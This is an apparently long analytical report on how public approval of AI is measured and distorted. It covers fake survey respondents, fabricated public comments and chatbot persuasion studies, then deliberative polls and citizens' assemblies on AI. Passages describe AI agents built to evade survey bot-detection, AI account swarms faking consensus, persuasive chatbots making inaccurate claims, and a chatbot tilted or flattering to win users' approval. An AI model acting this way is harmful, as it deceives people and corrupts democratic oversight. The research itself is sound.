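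Zhang and colleagues invited independent experts to build agents that could get past their tests. The agents whose designers had not seen the tests failed every time. One designer knew the tests fully and could practise on them, and that designer's agent was never caught. It cost $6.23 per survey, but the survey paid $1, so the researchers conclude that such an agent could not earn money. This should deter ordinary fraud, but it may not deter a company that wants permission, because 65 fake approvals would cost about $405.

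The strongest defence is to invite respondents instead of letting them volunteer. Pew draws home addresses at random and recruits by post, so nobody can open a hundred accounts. Its *Q&A* estimates that someone with five AI accounts could earn $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys, while a member of Pew's own panel who used AI to answer would earn about $22. That member would also still count as only one respondent, which matters more if the attacker's motive isn't money. Westwood agrees that address-based samples are probably immune. But they are slower and more expensive, so a government that relied on them would lose some of the speed that makes polling attractive.

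### Fabricated crowds

American agencies invite the public to comment on proposed rules, and journalists often treat the number of comments as a sign of public feeling. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms, received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. In 2021 the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

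Both sides of the net neutrality debate benefited from fake comments. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality, and investigators could not trace another 1.6 million on the same side. Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign for repeal that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments, at about 49 cents each. According to its internal documents, the campaign aimed to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

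The broadband industry's contractors were supposed to get people's consent before commenting in their names. One advertising firm claimed to have consent from more than 1.5 million people, but none of them had agreed. The firm had copied about 1.4 million of the names from records stolen in a data breach, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. A company could pay for public support in good faith and receive invented support, because contractors were paid for delivering names even if they hadn't checked them.

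AI makes such campaigns harder to recognise because it can word every message differently. In June 2025 Southern California's air regulator voted on a plan to charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its board usually receives only a handful of comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing this one. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by Government Technology, reports that a public affairs consultant sent them through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns.

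The regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the emails. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were fake, and it is unclear what CiviClick's AI did. The board rejected the plan by seven votes to five, but it had reasons to hesitate besides the emails, including opposition from almost 40 local governments and a federal prosecutor's threat to sue. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that environmental groups have asked officials to investigate.

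Until September 2026, people could inflate the comment count on the federal government's comment website without writing more comments. They could answer a question about how many others their submission represented, and the site added that number to the public total. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a test in which one total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, when the true number was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site has since removed the question.

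American law has a partial defence against this. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) explains that agencies must consider the substance of the arguments in comments, but have no duty to consider how many comments they receive. A million copies of a bad argument should count for no more than one. But the same rule would make comments useless for measuring approval, which requires counting people.

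Fake crowds on social media can also influence real people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of AI-controlled accounts, each with its own personality, could work together to create the appearance of a consensus. Older bots were easy to find because they posted the same text repeatedly. If people adjust their opinions to what everyone else seems to think, a swarm could change the results of a properly conducted poll as well as distort a sentiment score.

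The article warns about what AI makes possible but doesn't measure how many AI swarms exist or how well they work. According to the Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, the article's proposed defences include looking for statistically unlikely agreement and reducing the rewards for fake engagement. Platforms hold most of the data needed for these defences, and some belong to companies that build AI.

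### Persuasion by chatbot

A person who comes to approve of an AI system after talking to a chatbot is sincere when she tells a pollster so. Whether she has been manipulated depends largely on what the chatbot told her. An accurate account of the system's safety record may bring her closer to her informed preference, while an invented one takes her further from it, but in both cases she will tell the pollster that she approves.

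Two large studies from December 2025 show how far such conversations can move people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. When the researchers combined the most persuasive training and instructions, the average participant moved about 16 points towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale of agreement. Those who initially disagreed moved about 26 points. More than a third of a conversation's effect remained after a month.

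Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. Training a model specifically to persuade could matter more, so persuasive AI is not limited to the few companies with the largest models.

The AI persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. According to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in Science, each checkable claim added about 0.3 points, and some messages contained more than 20. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and about 30% of the most persuasive version's claims were inaccurate. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told 404 Media (*Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*) that falsehoods were not inherently more persuasive. A model pushed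 to supply more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making claims up.

In the other study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters to talk with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates in a real election. In the United States, about six minutes with a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Effects in Canada and Poland were larger, at around ten points for opposition voters. Lin and colleagues describe the effects as larger than those usually found for video advertisements, and about a third of the effect they measured lasted more than a month.

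The US result is a shift of 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, not the percentage of Trump voters who changed sides. Someone who moves from 20 to 24 still opposes the candidate, and a yes-or-no poll would show no change. Participants had also agreed to take part and knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect might differ outside an experiment. Some people would close the window after the first message, while others might be less guarded with a chatbot they already trusted.

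Lin and colleagues tested how well chatbots could persuade people about political candidates and a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, so their results don't show how well a chatbot would argue for AI. Many people have supported the same party for decades but have barely thought about superintelligence, so their views on superintelligence might be easier to change than their views on candidates. However, they might distrust a chatbot that praised its own maker.

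The maker of a popular chatbot could use it to win approval, without having to buy people's attention as political campaigns do. Some users will ask ChatGPT whether a new model is safe or whether governments should slow AI down. A slight tilt in the answers would reach more people than most advertising campaigns, and it would not appear in any record of political spending. The tilt could be unintentional, just as OpenAI unintentionally made GPT-4o flatter its users. Outsiders can look for a tilt by putting the same questions to chatbots from competing companies, although this would miss a tilt that the chatbots shared. A government could also repeat a poll after a month, when much of the effect of any recent persuasion should have faded.

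### Campaign money

Both sides of the argument over AI regulation also use older methods, such as political spending. Leading the Future, a group of political funds that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports the other side. Neither figure covers everything the two camps have raised, but the gap between them shows that a campaign's size may be a poor measure of how many people agree with it.

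This money may do little to change what people think of AI. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's fund, Fairshake, spent heavily on congressional races, and most of its advertisements did not mention cryptocurrency. It tried to elect friendly candidates and defeat hostile ones by campaigning on whatever issues would sway voters. If AI funds do the same, polls on AI could stay the same while the legislature becomes more favourable to AI companies. A company could then cite lawmakers' failure to act as permission, even though its investors had helped elect those lawmakers.

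Safety campaigns can also pay for a favourable poll result, since a poll costs far less than an election campaign. The Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute were open about the polls they used, so readers could examine the questions. A group that commissioned five polls and published only the most favourable would be much harder to catch.

### Who sets the agenda

Fake respondents are of little use against a mini-public, because the organisers choose the members, check who they are and often meet them in person. An attacker would do better to influence what the members discuss and what they read beforehand.

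The choice of question can rule out some answers. In 2020, Climate Assembly UK brought together 108 people to consider how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050, a date Parliament had already set. Members could choose between ways of heating homes or taxing flights, but campaigners who wanted a much earlier date complained that the assembly could not properly consider one. An AI company could similarly pay for an assembly on how to share the benefits of superintelligence. Its members might deliberate carefully and reach excellent conclusions, and the company could then present these as public support for the technology, even though nobody had asked the members whether to build it.

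Organisers can also influence the result through the briefing material they give participants. In 2007 the firm Opinion Leader Research ran meetings on nuclear power, attended by about a thousand people, for the British government, which favoured new nuclear power stations. Greenpeace complained that the information was one-sided. The market research industry's standards board upheld the complaint in 2008, finding that some of the material risked leading people towards a particular answer. By then the government had announced its support for new nuclear power stations.

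The usual defence is to have people from opposing sides approve the briefing before assembly members read it. Organisers can also publish all the material, let members call their own witnesses and allow them to reject the question. They could run a stronger check by holding two assemblies, with briefings by different teams, and seeing whether the results agree. All of this still depends on who picks the opposing sides. With AI, the developer may also be the only one who knows how a new model performed in safety tests, so even an honest organiser can brief members only on what the company has disclosed.

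The cheapest way to distort a measure depends on how it works, and so does the number of people who could do it.

| Measure | Cheapest attack | Who could mount it | Known defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in poll | Fake answers, at about five cents each in Westwood's estimate | Anyone who can get accounts on a survey panel | Random recruitment by post, or several detection tests that change often |
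| Probability poll | Slanted wording or a convenient choice of alternatives | Whoever commissions the poll | Published questions, with different versions for random groups |
| User ratings | A product that flatters its users | The company that makes it | Independent tests of the product's behaviour |
| Adoption figures | Adding AI to a product people already use | The company that owns the product | Counting only people who chose to use the AI |
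| Social media sentiment | AI-controlled accounts that seem to agree | Companies, campaign groups and governments | Searching for statistically unlikely agreement |
| Number of public comments | Messages in other people's names | Industry groups, campaigners or one determined student | Contacting a sample of senders, or judging only the arguments |
| Mini-public | A narrow question or one-sided briefing | The organiser or whoever pays for it | Approval of the material by opposing sides, and witnesses chosen by members |

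## What people think after learning and deliberating

Researchers need an estimate of people's informed preference to tell whether a campaign or a chatbot has moved them away from it. An ordinary poll can't supply one because most respondents know little about AI. Researchers can instead use statistics to predict how people would answer if they knew more, or teach a sample of people about AI, let them discuss it, and ask them again.

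### Predicting opinion at full knowledge

In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), the political scientist Larry Bartels studied six American presidential elections. He estimated how voting varied with knowledge among people of similar backgrounds, then predicted how everyone would have voted if fully informed. By his estimate, incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate. Scott Althaus applied the method to policy questions in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003) and found that full knowledge would have moved the majority to the other side on some of them.

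Suppose pollsters ask 1,000 adults whether hospitals should let an AI system decide which patients see a doctor first. They also give each person a short pass-or-fail quiz about such systems. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the only background fact they record is whether each person has a degree.

| Group | People | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates who passed | 300 | 180 (60%) |
| Graduates who failed | 100 | 50 (50%) |
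| Non-graduates who passed | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Non-graduates who failed | 500 | 250 (50%) |

The poll would report 51% support. To estimate informed support, the researcher first fits a model of opinion:

chance of being in favour = a + b × degree + c × knowledge + d × (degree × knowledge)

Degree and knowledge are each 1 for people who have them and 0 for people who don't. In this example a is 0.5, b is 0, c is −0.2 and d is 0.3. The last term allows the effect of knowledge to differ between graduates and non-graduates, and here knowledge raises support among graduates and lowers it among non-graduates. The researcher then sets knowledge to 1 for everyone, leaves their degrees as they are, and averages the predictions. The 400 graduates now have a 60% chance of being in favour and the 600 non-graduates a 30% chance, so predicted support is 42%.

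Counting only the people who passed the quiz would give 52.5%, because three-quarters of them are graduates. The model corrects for that and takes almost no extra work to run on any survey that includes a quiz.

Its weakness is that nobody assigned knowledge at random. The 42% depends on the assumption that the 500 non-graduates who failed would come to think like the 100 who passed. Perhaps those 100 read about hospital AI because a system had once misjudged a relative. Teaching the other 500 the same facts would not give them that experience, so they might not reach the same opinion. A researcher can add more facts about people's backgrounds to the model, but only those the survey recorded.

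News reports sometimes make a cruder version of this mistake. *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026) relied on Gallup's finding that Americans' self-rated knowledge of AI and their belief that it does more harm than good had both risen. Those are national trends, so the people who learned more may not be those who turned against AI.

There is better evidence that people who know more about AI are warier of it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that the people who understood AI least were typically the most willing to use it. These people were more likely to find AI magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require a human, but they did not think it more capable or more ethical than others did. A model in Bartels's style would predict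 from this that a fully informed public would use AI less. But being willing to use a product is different from approving of its release, and here too people had acquired their knowledge in their own ways.

### The deliberative poll

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, devised a method that gives people the knowledge instead of predicting its effect. A deliberative poll has six steps:

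1. The organisers draw a random sample of the population and survey it before inviting people to take part, so that they can compare those who come with those who don't.
2. Participants receive briefing material with arguments for and against each proposal. Advisers with different views check it for balance.
3. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups.
4. Each group writes questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
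5. Participants answer the original survey again, individually.
6. A control group answers both surveys without deliberating, which shows how much opinion would have changed anyway.

Unlike the members of a citizens' assembly, participants do not write recommendations or have to agree on anything, which reduces the pressure to go along with the group. Under the guidelines summarised in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026), moderators may not give opinions, call for a show of hands or correct false statements, so a false claim can stand until an expert answers it.

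Learning and deliberating can greatly change people's views. In a series of deliberative polls that Texas electricity companies held in the late 1990s, the share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from about half to more than 80%.

Since 2018 Stanford has also run these events by video, on a platform that manages the speaking queue and prompts quiet people to talk. More than 30,000 people had taken part by the end of 2025. Gelauff and colleagues, who built the platform, cite a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person, to use ordinary video calls with a human moderator, or to use the platform without a moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups.

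In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (AI & Society, 2024), Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, including Fishkin, used the method to poll Norwegians on whether officials should use AI to help decide where to settle refugees, whom to place on a welfare-to-work programme and whom to release on parole. As Gelauff and colleagues note, the researchers measured the poll's effect by comparing two groups that deliberated on different topics, so a difference between the groups is more likely to come from what people learned about AI than from taking part in a discussion. Participants became more supportive overall after learning about these uses, whereas the findings on AI literacy would lead one to expect the opposite. However, they were judging defined tasks under a public authority, and might have reacted differently to a company's plan to release a general-purpose system.

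### Meta's Community Forums

The best-documented deliberative polls on generative AI are the ones that Meta, which owns Facebook, ran with Stanford. On a weekend in October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report what they thought before and after:

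| Country | AI has a positive impact | Chatbots should use past conversations without telling the user | Chatbots should use them if the user knows and can delete them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 78% → 82% | 42% → 30% | 77% → 83% |
| Germany | 56% → 61% | 34% → 25% | 78% → 81% |
| Spain | 66% → 75% | 45% → 38% | 75% → 88% |
| United States | 50% → 54% | 44% → 34% | 67% → 78% |

Participants came to like AI slightly more and also became stricter about how it should treat them. A company that reported only the increase in liking would be accurate but would leave out the conditions people attached.

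A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. German participants' support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling users fell by 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 10, but it also fell by 0.50 in the German control group, who only filled in the two surveys. The forum might have caused the remaining 0.19, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Across 36 proposals in four countries, the participants' change differed significantly from the control group's in 30 of 144 comparisons, when chance would produce about seven. So the forum changed some opinions, including those on using past conversations in secret, but left most roughly where they would have been without it.

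The published comparison with the control group does not cover the question about AI's overall impact. The rise of four to nine points may therefore have come from deliberation, from the news, or from trying a chatbot before the second survey, as many participants did.

The American participants were more likely to have used a chatbot than American adults in general, although Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative of their countries. About 60% of the Americans had already used ChatGPT or something similar, whereas Pew found that only 33% of American adults had used a chatbot in 2024. Recruitment produced this difference, because YouGov used opt-in panels and fewer than one in ten of the 16,344 people it first interviewed ended up taking part. The control group came from the same pool of interested people, so it cannot correct for the difference, and weighting by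 age, sex and education did not remove it.

It is also unclear how well informed these preferences were. The share of German participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose from 40% to 60% after the event, but the share of American participants who could say what kind of data language models learn from rose only from 20% to 24%. The platform's records show that participants spent an average of about two hours in the discussion rooms, in addition to the expert sessions. If they had shared the scheduled time equally, each would have had about 12 minutes to speak on 38 proposals.

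Meta's announcement, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024), made the changes of opinion look bigger than they were. It reported that perspectives had changed "by as much as 20.5%" on some questions, but that figure matches the German improvement on a knowledge question about hallucination. The largest shifts on the policy proposals were about 16 points.

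Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits the results with shaping its rules on chatbot memory, its notices to users and its choice of a more neutral default personality. Outsiders cannot check what Meta would have done otherwise. The company's rules differed from the participants' views on romance. At least 72% in every country wanted chatbots to offer only friendly companionship, but in August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed that passage after Reuters asked about it.

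A second forum on generative AI, in October 2024, brought together almost 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey to discuss AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Belief in AI's benefits rose considerably in several countries, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, and the share of Turkish participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. Participants wanted to choose actively whether an agent remembered them, and were uneasy about agents that acted without showing what they were doing. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes the results as broad support for "a vision for personalized AI" and mentions that "personal superintelligence" is approaching. The participants had discussed memory settings and clarifying questions, but had not been asked about superintelligence.

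Later events have involved more companies. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a forum with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if the user had to approve the final step. Another 550 people in the same two countries discussed AI wearables, such as smart glasses, with Meta. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that they most strongly supported letting users control when the devices record.

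In October 2025, Stanford also polled people on a law instead of a product. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes how 254 Americans, 52 of them in a separate Colorado sample, considered the proposals in Colorado's act on algorithms that make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. This is closer to a question of permission, because a legislature can impose such rules on companies that don't want them. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore calls Meta's forums "one-off pilots measuring sentiment" and wants the company to turn them into a permanent global institution.

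### What short messages do

Experiments with short texts make the effect of information easier to isolate because researchers can assign the texts at random, though they can't reproduce a weekend of discussion. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a text about how AI can save energy, a text about how much energy it consumes, or neither (the control group). Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to +100.

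The control group's average rating was about 9. The favourable text raised the rating by 21 points and the unfavourable one lowered it by 29, so the two groups of readers ended up 50 points apart even though both had learned something about AI. Views on policy moved less. The unfavourable text increased support for regulating AI companies by about five points on a similar scale. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made hardly any difference.

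People who read either text also rated themselves as less well informed than the control group did, perhaps because they had discovered how much they didn't know. If so, self-rated knowledge of the kind Gallup measures can fall as people learn, which is another reason to distrust the headline about people who learn more.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment on political arguments, with 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Only 24% of the control group knew that language models work by prediction, but 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. Other participants first read a statement by a fictitious politician. An optimistic statement reduced the share who wanted intervention by 2.6 percentage points, and a pessimistic one increased it by 6.7.

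A third statement, which combined the hopes and the fears, increased demand for intervention by 4 points, so giving both sides equal space still shifted opinion. That isn't necessarily a fault, because people who hear both sides for the first time may have good reason to become more cautious. But the organiser of a deliberative poll cannot prove that a briefing is neutral by showing that it covers both sides equally.

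The optimistic and balanced statements also reduced people's willingness to sign a petition on the subject by about three points, from 45% in the control group. Only around 3% of all participants went on to sign one. Battiston and colleagues found that the optimistic and pessimistic statements each had more effect on people who started out with the opposite view, so opinions moved closer together.

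### Experts and the public

AI experts are more optimistic about AI than the public is. Pew surveyed 1,013 American experts in 2024, mostly people who had written for or spoken at AI conferences, and found that 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. An AI company might conclude that the public would favour AI if it understood the technology.

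The experts also have more to gain from AI. About three-quarters of them expected it to benefit them personally, compared with about a quarter of the public. Many earn their living from it, and people who expected AI to be harmful may never have entered the field. The experts' confidence may therefore reflect who chose to work in AI as well as what they know about it.

Differences among AI experts suggest that technical knowledge alone doesn't explain why they are more positive about AI than the public. In Pew's survey, 63% of the male experts but only 36% of the female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Experts at universities were also much less confident than those at private companies that firms would develop AI responsibly. Technical knowledge is unlikely to account for either gap, since all of these people work on AI. Expertise may still explain part of the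 difference between experts and the public, because even the female experts were about twice as positive as the public.

Deliberation offers a rough check on whether knowledge explains the gap between experts and the public, because it informs people who have no career at stake. The share of Americans at Meta's 2023 forum who saw AI's impact as positive rose by less than five points, while the gap between Pew's experts and the public was 39 points. The questions differ, and people learn less in a weekend than in a research career, but the result doesn't suggest that a briefing would close most of the gap.

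The experts' optimism is poor evidence for leaving companies alone. More than half of the experts, like more than half of the public, worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The experts also know more about building AI than about its social effects, so an expert on neural networks may be no better than a clerk at predicting how AI will affect clerks.

### Volunteers and recruits in GM Nation

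In the summer of 2003, before deciding whether to let farmers grow genetically modified crops commercially, the British government sponsored a public debate called GM Nation. Anyone could attend one of several hundred meetings or fill in a questionnaire. About 37,000 people returned the questionnaire, and their answers were overwhelmingly opposed to the crops. More than half said they never wanted to see them grown in Britain.

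The organisers suspected that people with strong views would dominate, so they also recruited 77 members of the public who had not been involved in the issue. They met in small groups, spent two weeks reading and gathering information, and met again. At first they knew less than the volunteers and were much less certain. As they learned, they became more aware of possible benefits for medicine and poorer countries, but their doubts about growing the crops hardened.

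Academic evaluators later commissioned a survey of the general public, which found 36% opposed to GM food, 13% in favour and most of the rest undecided. The volunteers' answers matched the direction of public opinion but greatly overstated its strength. The 77 recruits better showed how undecided people react to information, but they were too few to yield reliable percentages.

A public meeting on AI would probably attract campaigners, people who fear for their jobs and employees of AI companies, and the result would depend on which group had the most people there. GM Nation also shows that learning about a technology doesn't always make people more favourable to it, although it did in the Norwegian poll on AI.

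None of this bound the government. In March 2004 it conditionally approved one variety of GM maize, but the manufacturer, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

### A sample that has changed

Recruiting people at random avoids the bias of relying on volunteers, but deliberation can then move the participants' views away from the public's. Suppose a random sample of 500 people opposes the release of an AI system by 60% to 40%, spends a weekend studying it, and ends up in favour by the same margin. The rest of the country has not read the briefing or questioned the experts, and about 60% of it still opposes a system that it will have to live with.

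Fishkin accepts the description but does not see it as a fault. He argues that a deliberative poll is supposed to recommend rather than to describe or predict. An ordinary poll already shows what people think when they have barely considered a subject. Because participants in a deliberative poll started out like everyone else, their later answers show what the public would think if it had the same chance to learn. He believes this gives officials and voters a reason to take those answers seriously.

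That reply assumes that the participants started out like everyone else, which is doubtful when fewer than one in ten of the people first interviewed take part, as at Meta's 2023 forum. It also assumes that another sample would reach similar conclusions. Meta's four national groups deliberated separately, which partly tests this. All four turned further against the secret use of past conversations, but support for chatbots being humanlike at all rose by 16 points in Spain and fell by two in Germany. Some informed preferences may therefore be fairly stable, while others may depend on the country or on how the discussion happens to go.

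Even a perfect estimate would measure only what people would say after deliberating, and Dworkin's painting example shows why that differs from what they have agreed to. The 60% who object on Monday have not changed their minds just because a sample did. A government could reasonably publish the sample's reasons and try to persuade the people who object.

In 2004, Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a national holiday, Deliberation Day, shortly before each presidential election. All voters could discuss the main issues in small groups that day and then cast their own votes in the election. Most of the people deciding would then have deliberated first. Gelauff and colleagues think online platforms could make this much cheaper, but they say the approach would first need testing at scale. The largest event on their platform so far, on bullying in virtual reality, had fewer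 than 8,000 participants in 32 countries.

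## Citizens' assemblies and juries on AI

Governments that want considered advice from the public usually convene a citizens' assembly of a few dozen people, because giving a whole electorate a day off to deliberate would be expensive. A citizens' jury is similar but usually smaller. It is named after the courtroom jury because its members question expert witnesses before reaching a verdict. By November 2021 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies on subjects from drug policy to abortion, according to DemocracyNext's *AI governance*.

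### From 7,000 letters to 40 people

EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Switzerland's statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses for recruitment. Of the people who received a letter, 734 filled in a questionnaire about AI. Of those, 177 said they could attend all four days, and the organisers chose 40.

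The organisers chose 40 of the 177 volunteers using a form of stratified selection, which means drawing by lot while making the group match the population on chosen traits. They set targets for age, sex, education and political position, and gave each volunteer a chance of selection that would bring the group as close as possible to all the targets at once. A simple draw would probably have produced too many graduates, because about 49% of the volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 44% of everyone who answered the questionnaire. In the final group, 37.5% had a university-level education.

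On the first weekend, the members heard lectures on AI, questioned two members of parliament and sorted their concerns into eight categories. On the second weekend, they cut the eight categories to five and drafted proposals in small groups. They then settled the wording together on a large screen, voting where they disagreed.

### What the assemblies recommended

Five of these bodies show how much the tasks and time allowed can vary.

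| Body | Members and time | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian jury, 2023 | 30 people, 18 days, mostly online | When, if ever, health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease | Support for clinical use under strong governance |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | 60 people, three weekends | The future of AI in Europe | Nine key messages |
| Irish jury, 2024 | 24 people, about 12 weeks, online and in person | AI in health care | 25 recommendations |
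| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 people, four days | AI in general, with members choosing the issues | 20 proposals |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | 29 people, three weekends | How the county should use AI | 35 recommendations |

Belgium convened its panel while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. Belgian FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues* sums up the panel's nine messages as a call for a responsible, ambitious and beneficial approach that leaves no one behind. The panel could hardly have influenced the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, because negotiators had agreed its text in December 2023, two months before the members first met. Press Club Brussels reported that some gap remained between the Act and the members' concerns, particularly about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment. The Act does require some labelling of deepfakes,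 so the members seem to have wanted it to go further on that subject.

IPPOSI, a non-government association of patient groups, scientists and industry, organised the Irish jury. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported that any adult living in Ireland could apply to join. The jurors wanted strong legislation and based their recommendations on the belief that AI should always work alongside humans, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). Medical Independent's *Regulation for AI in healthcare required sooner rather than later* (2025) reports that they also supported introducing low-risk, human-supervised tools early to ease pressure on the health service. They put their case to the ministers for health and enterprise in an open letter, which the ministers were free to ignore. iheed's *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025)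 notes that the process also produced a minority report, so readers could see that some jurors disagreed.

The assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, had a closer link to the people in power. The county council agreed in advance to receive its proposals and respond to them, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. The organisers posted 15,000 letters and hand-delivered about 250 more to social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 residents took part, which is roughly the number planned, but reporters who attended counted 29.

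Each member received $500. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that they voted anonymously by phone on more than 50 proposals, each needing 80% support to pass. The 35 that passed would require humans to make final decisions and staff to disclose when AI helped answer an email, and would create an oversight board of experts, residents and county employees. A proposal that the county not use AI to replace a whole department or type of job failed with 79% support. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of passing.

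Members presented their report on 8 July 2026, and the council recognised their work (Richmond 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). Recognition does not change how the county uses AI. Jared Mead, one of the two councilmembers behind the project, said that the council probably couldn't adopt all the proposals, but that he would be disappointed if it filed them away (Sanford 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*).

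### A poll and an assembly side by side

The Swiss project allows an unusually direct comparison between a survey and an assembly, because the 40 assembly members came from the 734 people who had answered the survey. Survey respondents could choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy from a list, while assembly members wrote their own.

| Subject | Survey of 734 people | Assembly of 40 |
|---|---|---|
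| Feelings about AI | 37% positive, 30% neutral, 31% negative | More favourable on average by the end |
| Who should govern it | 31% said the Swiss government, 27% did not know | A new federal office for AI |
| Telling humans from machines | 90% wanted AI systems to identify themselves | A label for work made by humans |
| Personal data | 68% made it a priority | Part of one issue, with ethics and cybercrime |
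| Jobs | About 17% made them a priority | One of five issues, including a tax or levy on providers that cause lasting job losses |
| Fair access to AI | About 10% made it a priority | Part of one of the five issues |

Jobs and access were far more prominent in the assembly than in the survey. Someone who had only the survey would have told the government to concentrate on personal data. The assembly gave less prominence to the risk that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. In the survey, 63% were very or extremely concerned about this risk, and 40% made preventing it a priority. None of the assembly's proposals specifically addresses it, although the assembly asks in the preamble for limits on AI systems that make decisions by themselves.

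Deliberation may have changed what people considered important, but the two formats could also explain much of the difference. A respondent limited to two choices might well leave out jobs even if she cared about them, whereas an assembly choosing five issues has room to include them. The survey is also a weak guide to the views of the whole population, because only about one in ten people answered it, and its organisers suspect that the technical subject put some people off.

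The survey measured how many people held each opinion but could not turn those opinions into policies. The assembly did not publish how many members backed each policy it wrote, so the tax on AI providers might have had the support of 21 members or all 40. To learn whether voters would accept the tax, a government would have to ask them separately.

An exit survey of 39 members showed a more favourable view of AI. The change was statistically significant, but there was no control group.

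EPFL also stood to benefit from one of the recommendations. Marcel Salathé, co-director of its AI Center, gave the main lecture, and the members later asked for lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL and Apertus, a language model it helped to build. EPFL may not have influenced this request. Universities were already the most trusted developers of AI in the survey, and members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But if a company had hosted an assembly that recommended funding its own products, few people would accept high ratings from the participants as sufficient evidence of its neutrality.

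### Whether to use AI, or only how

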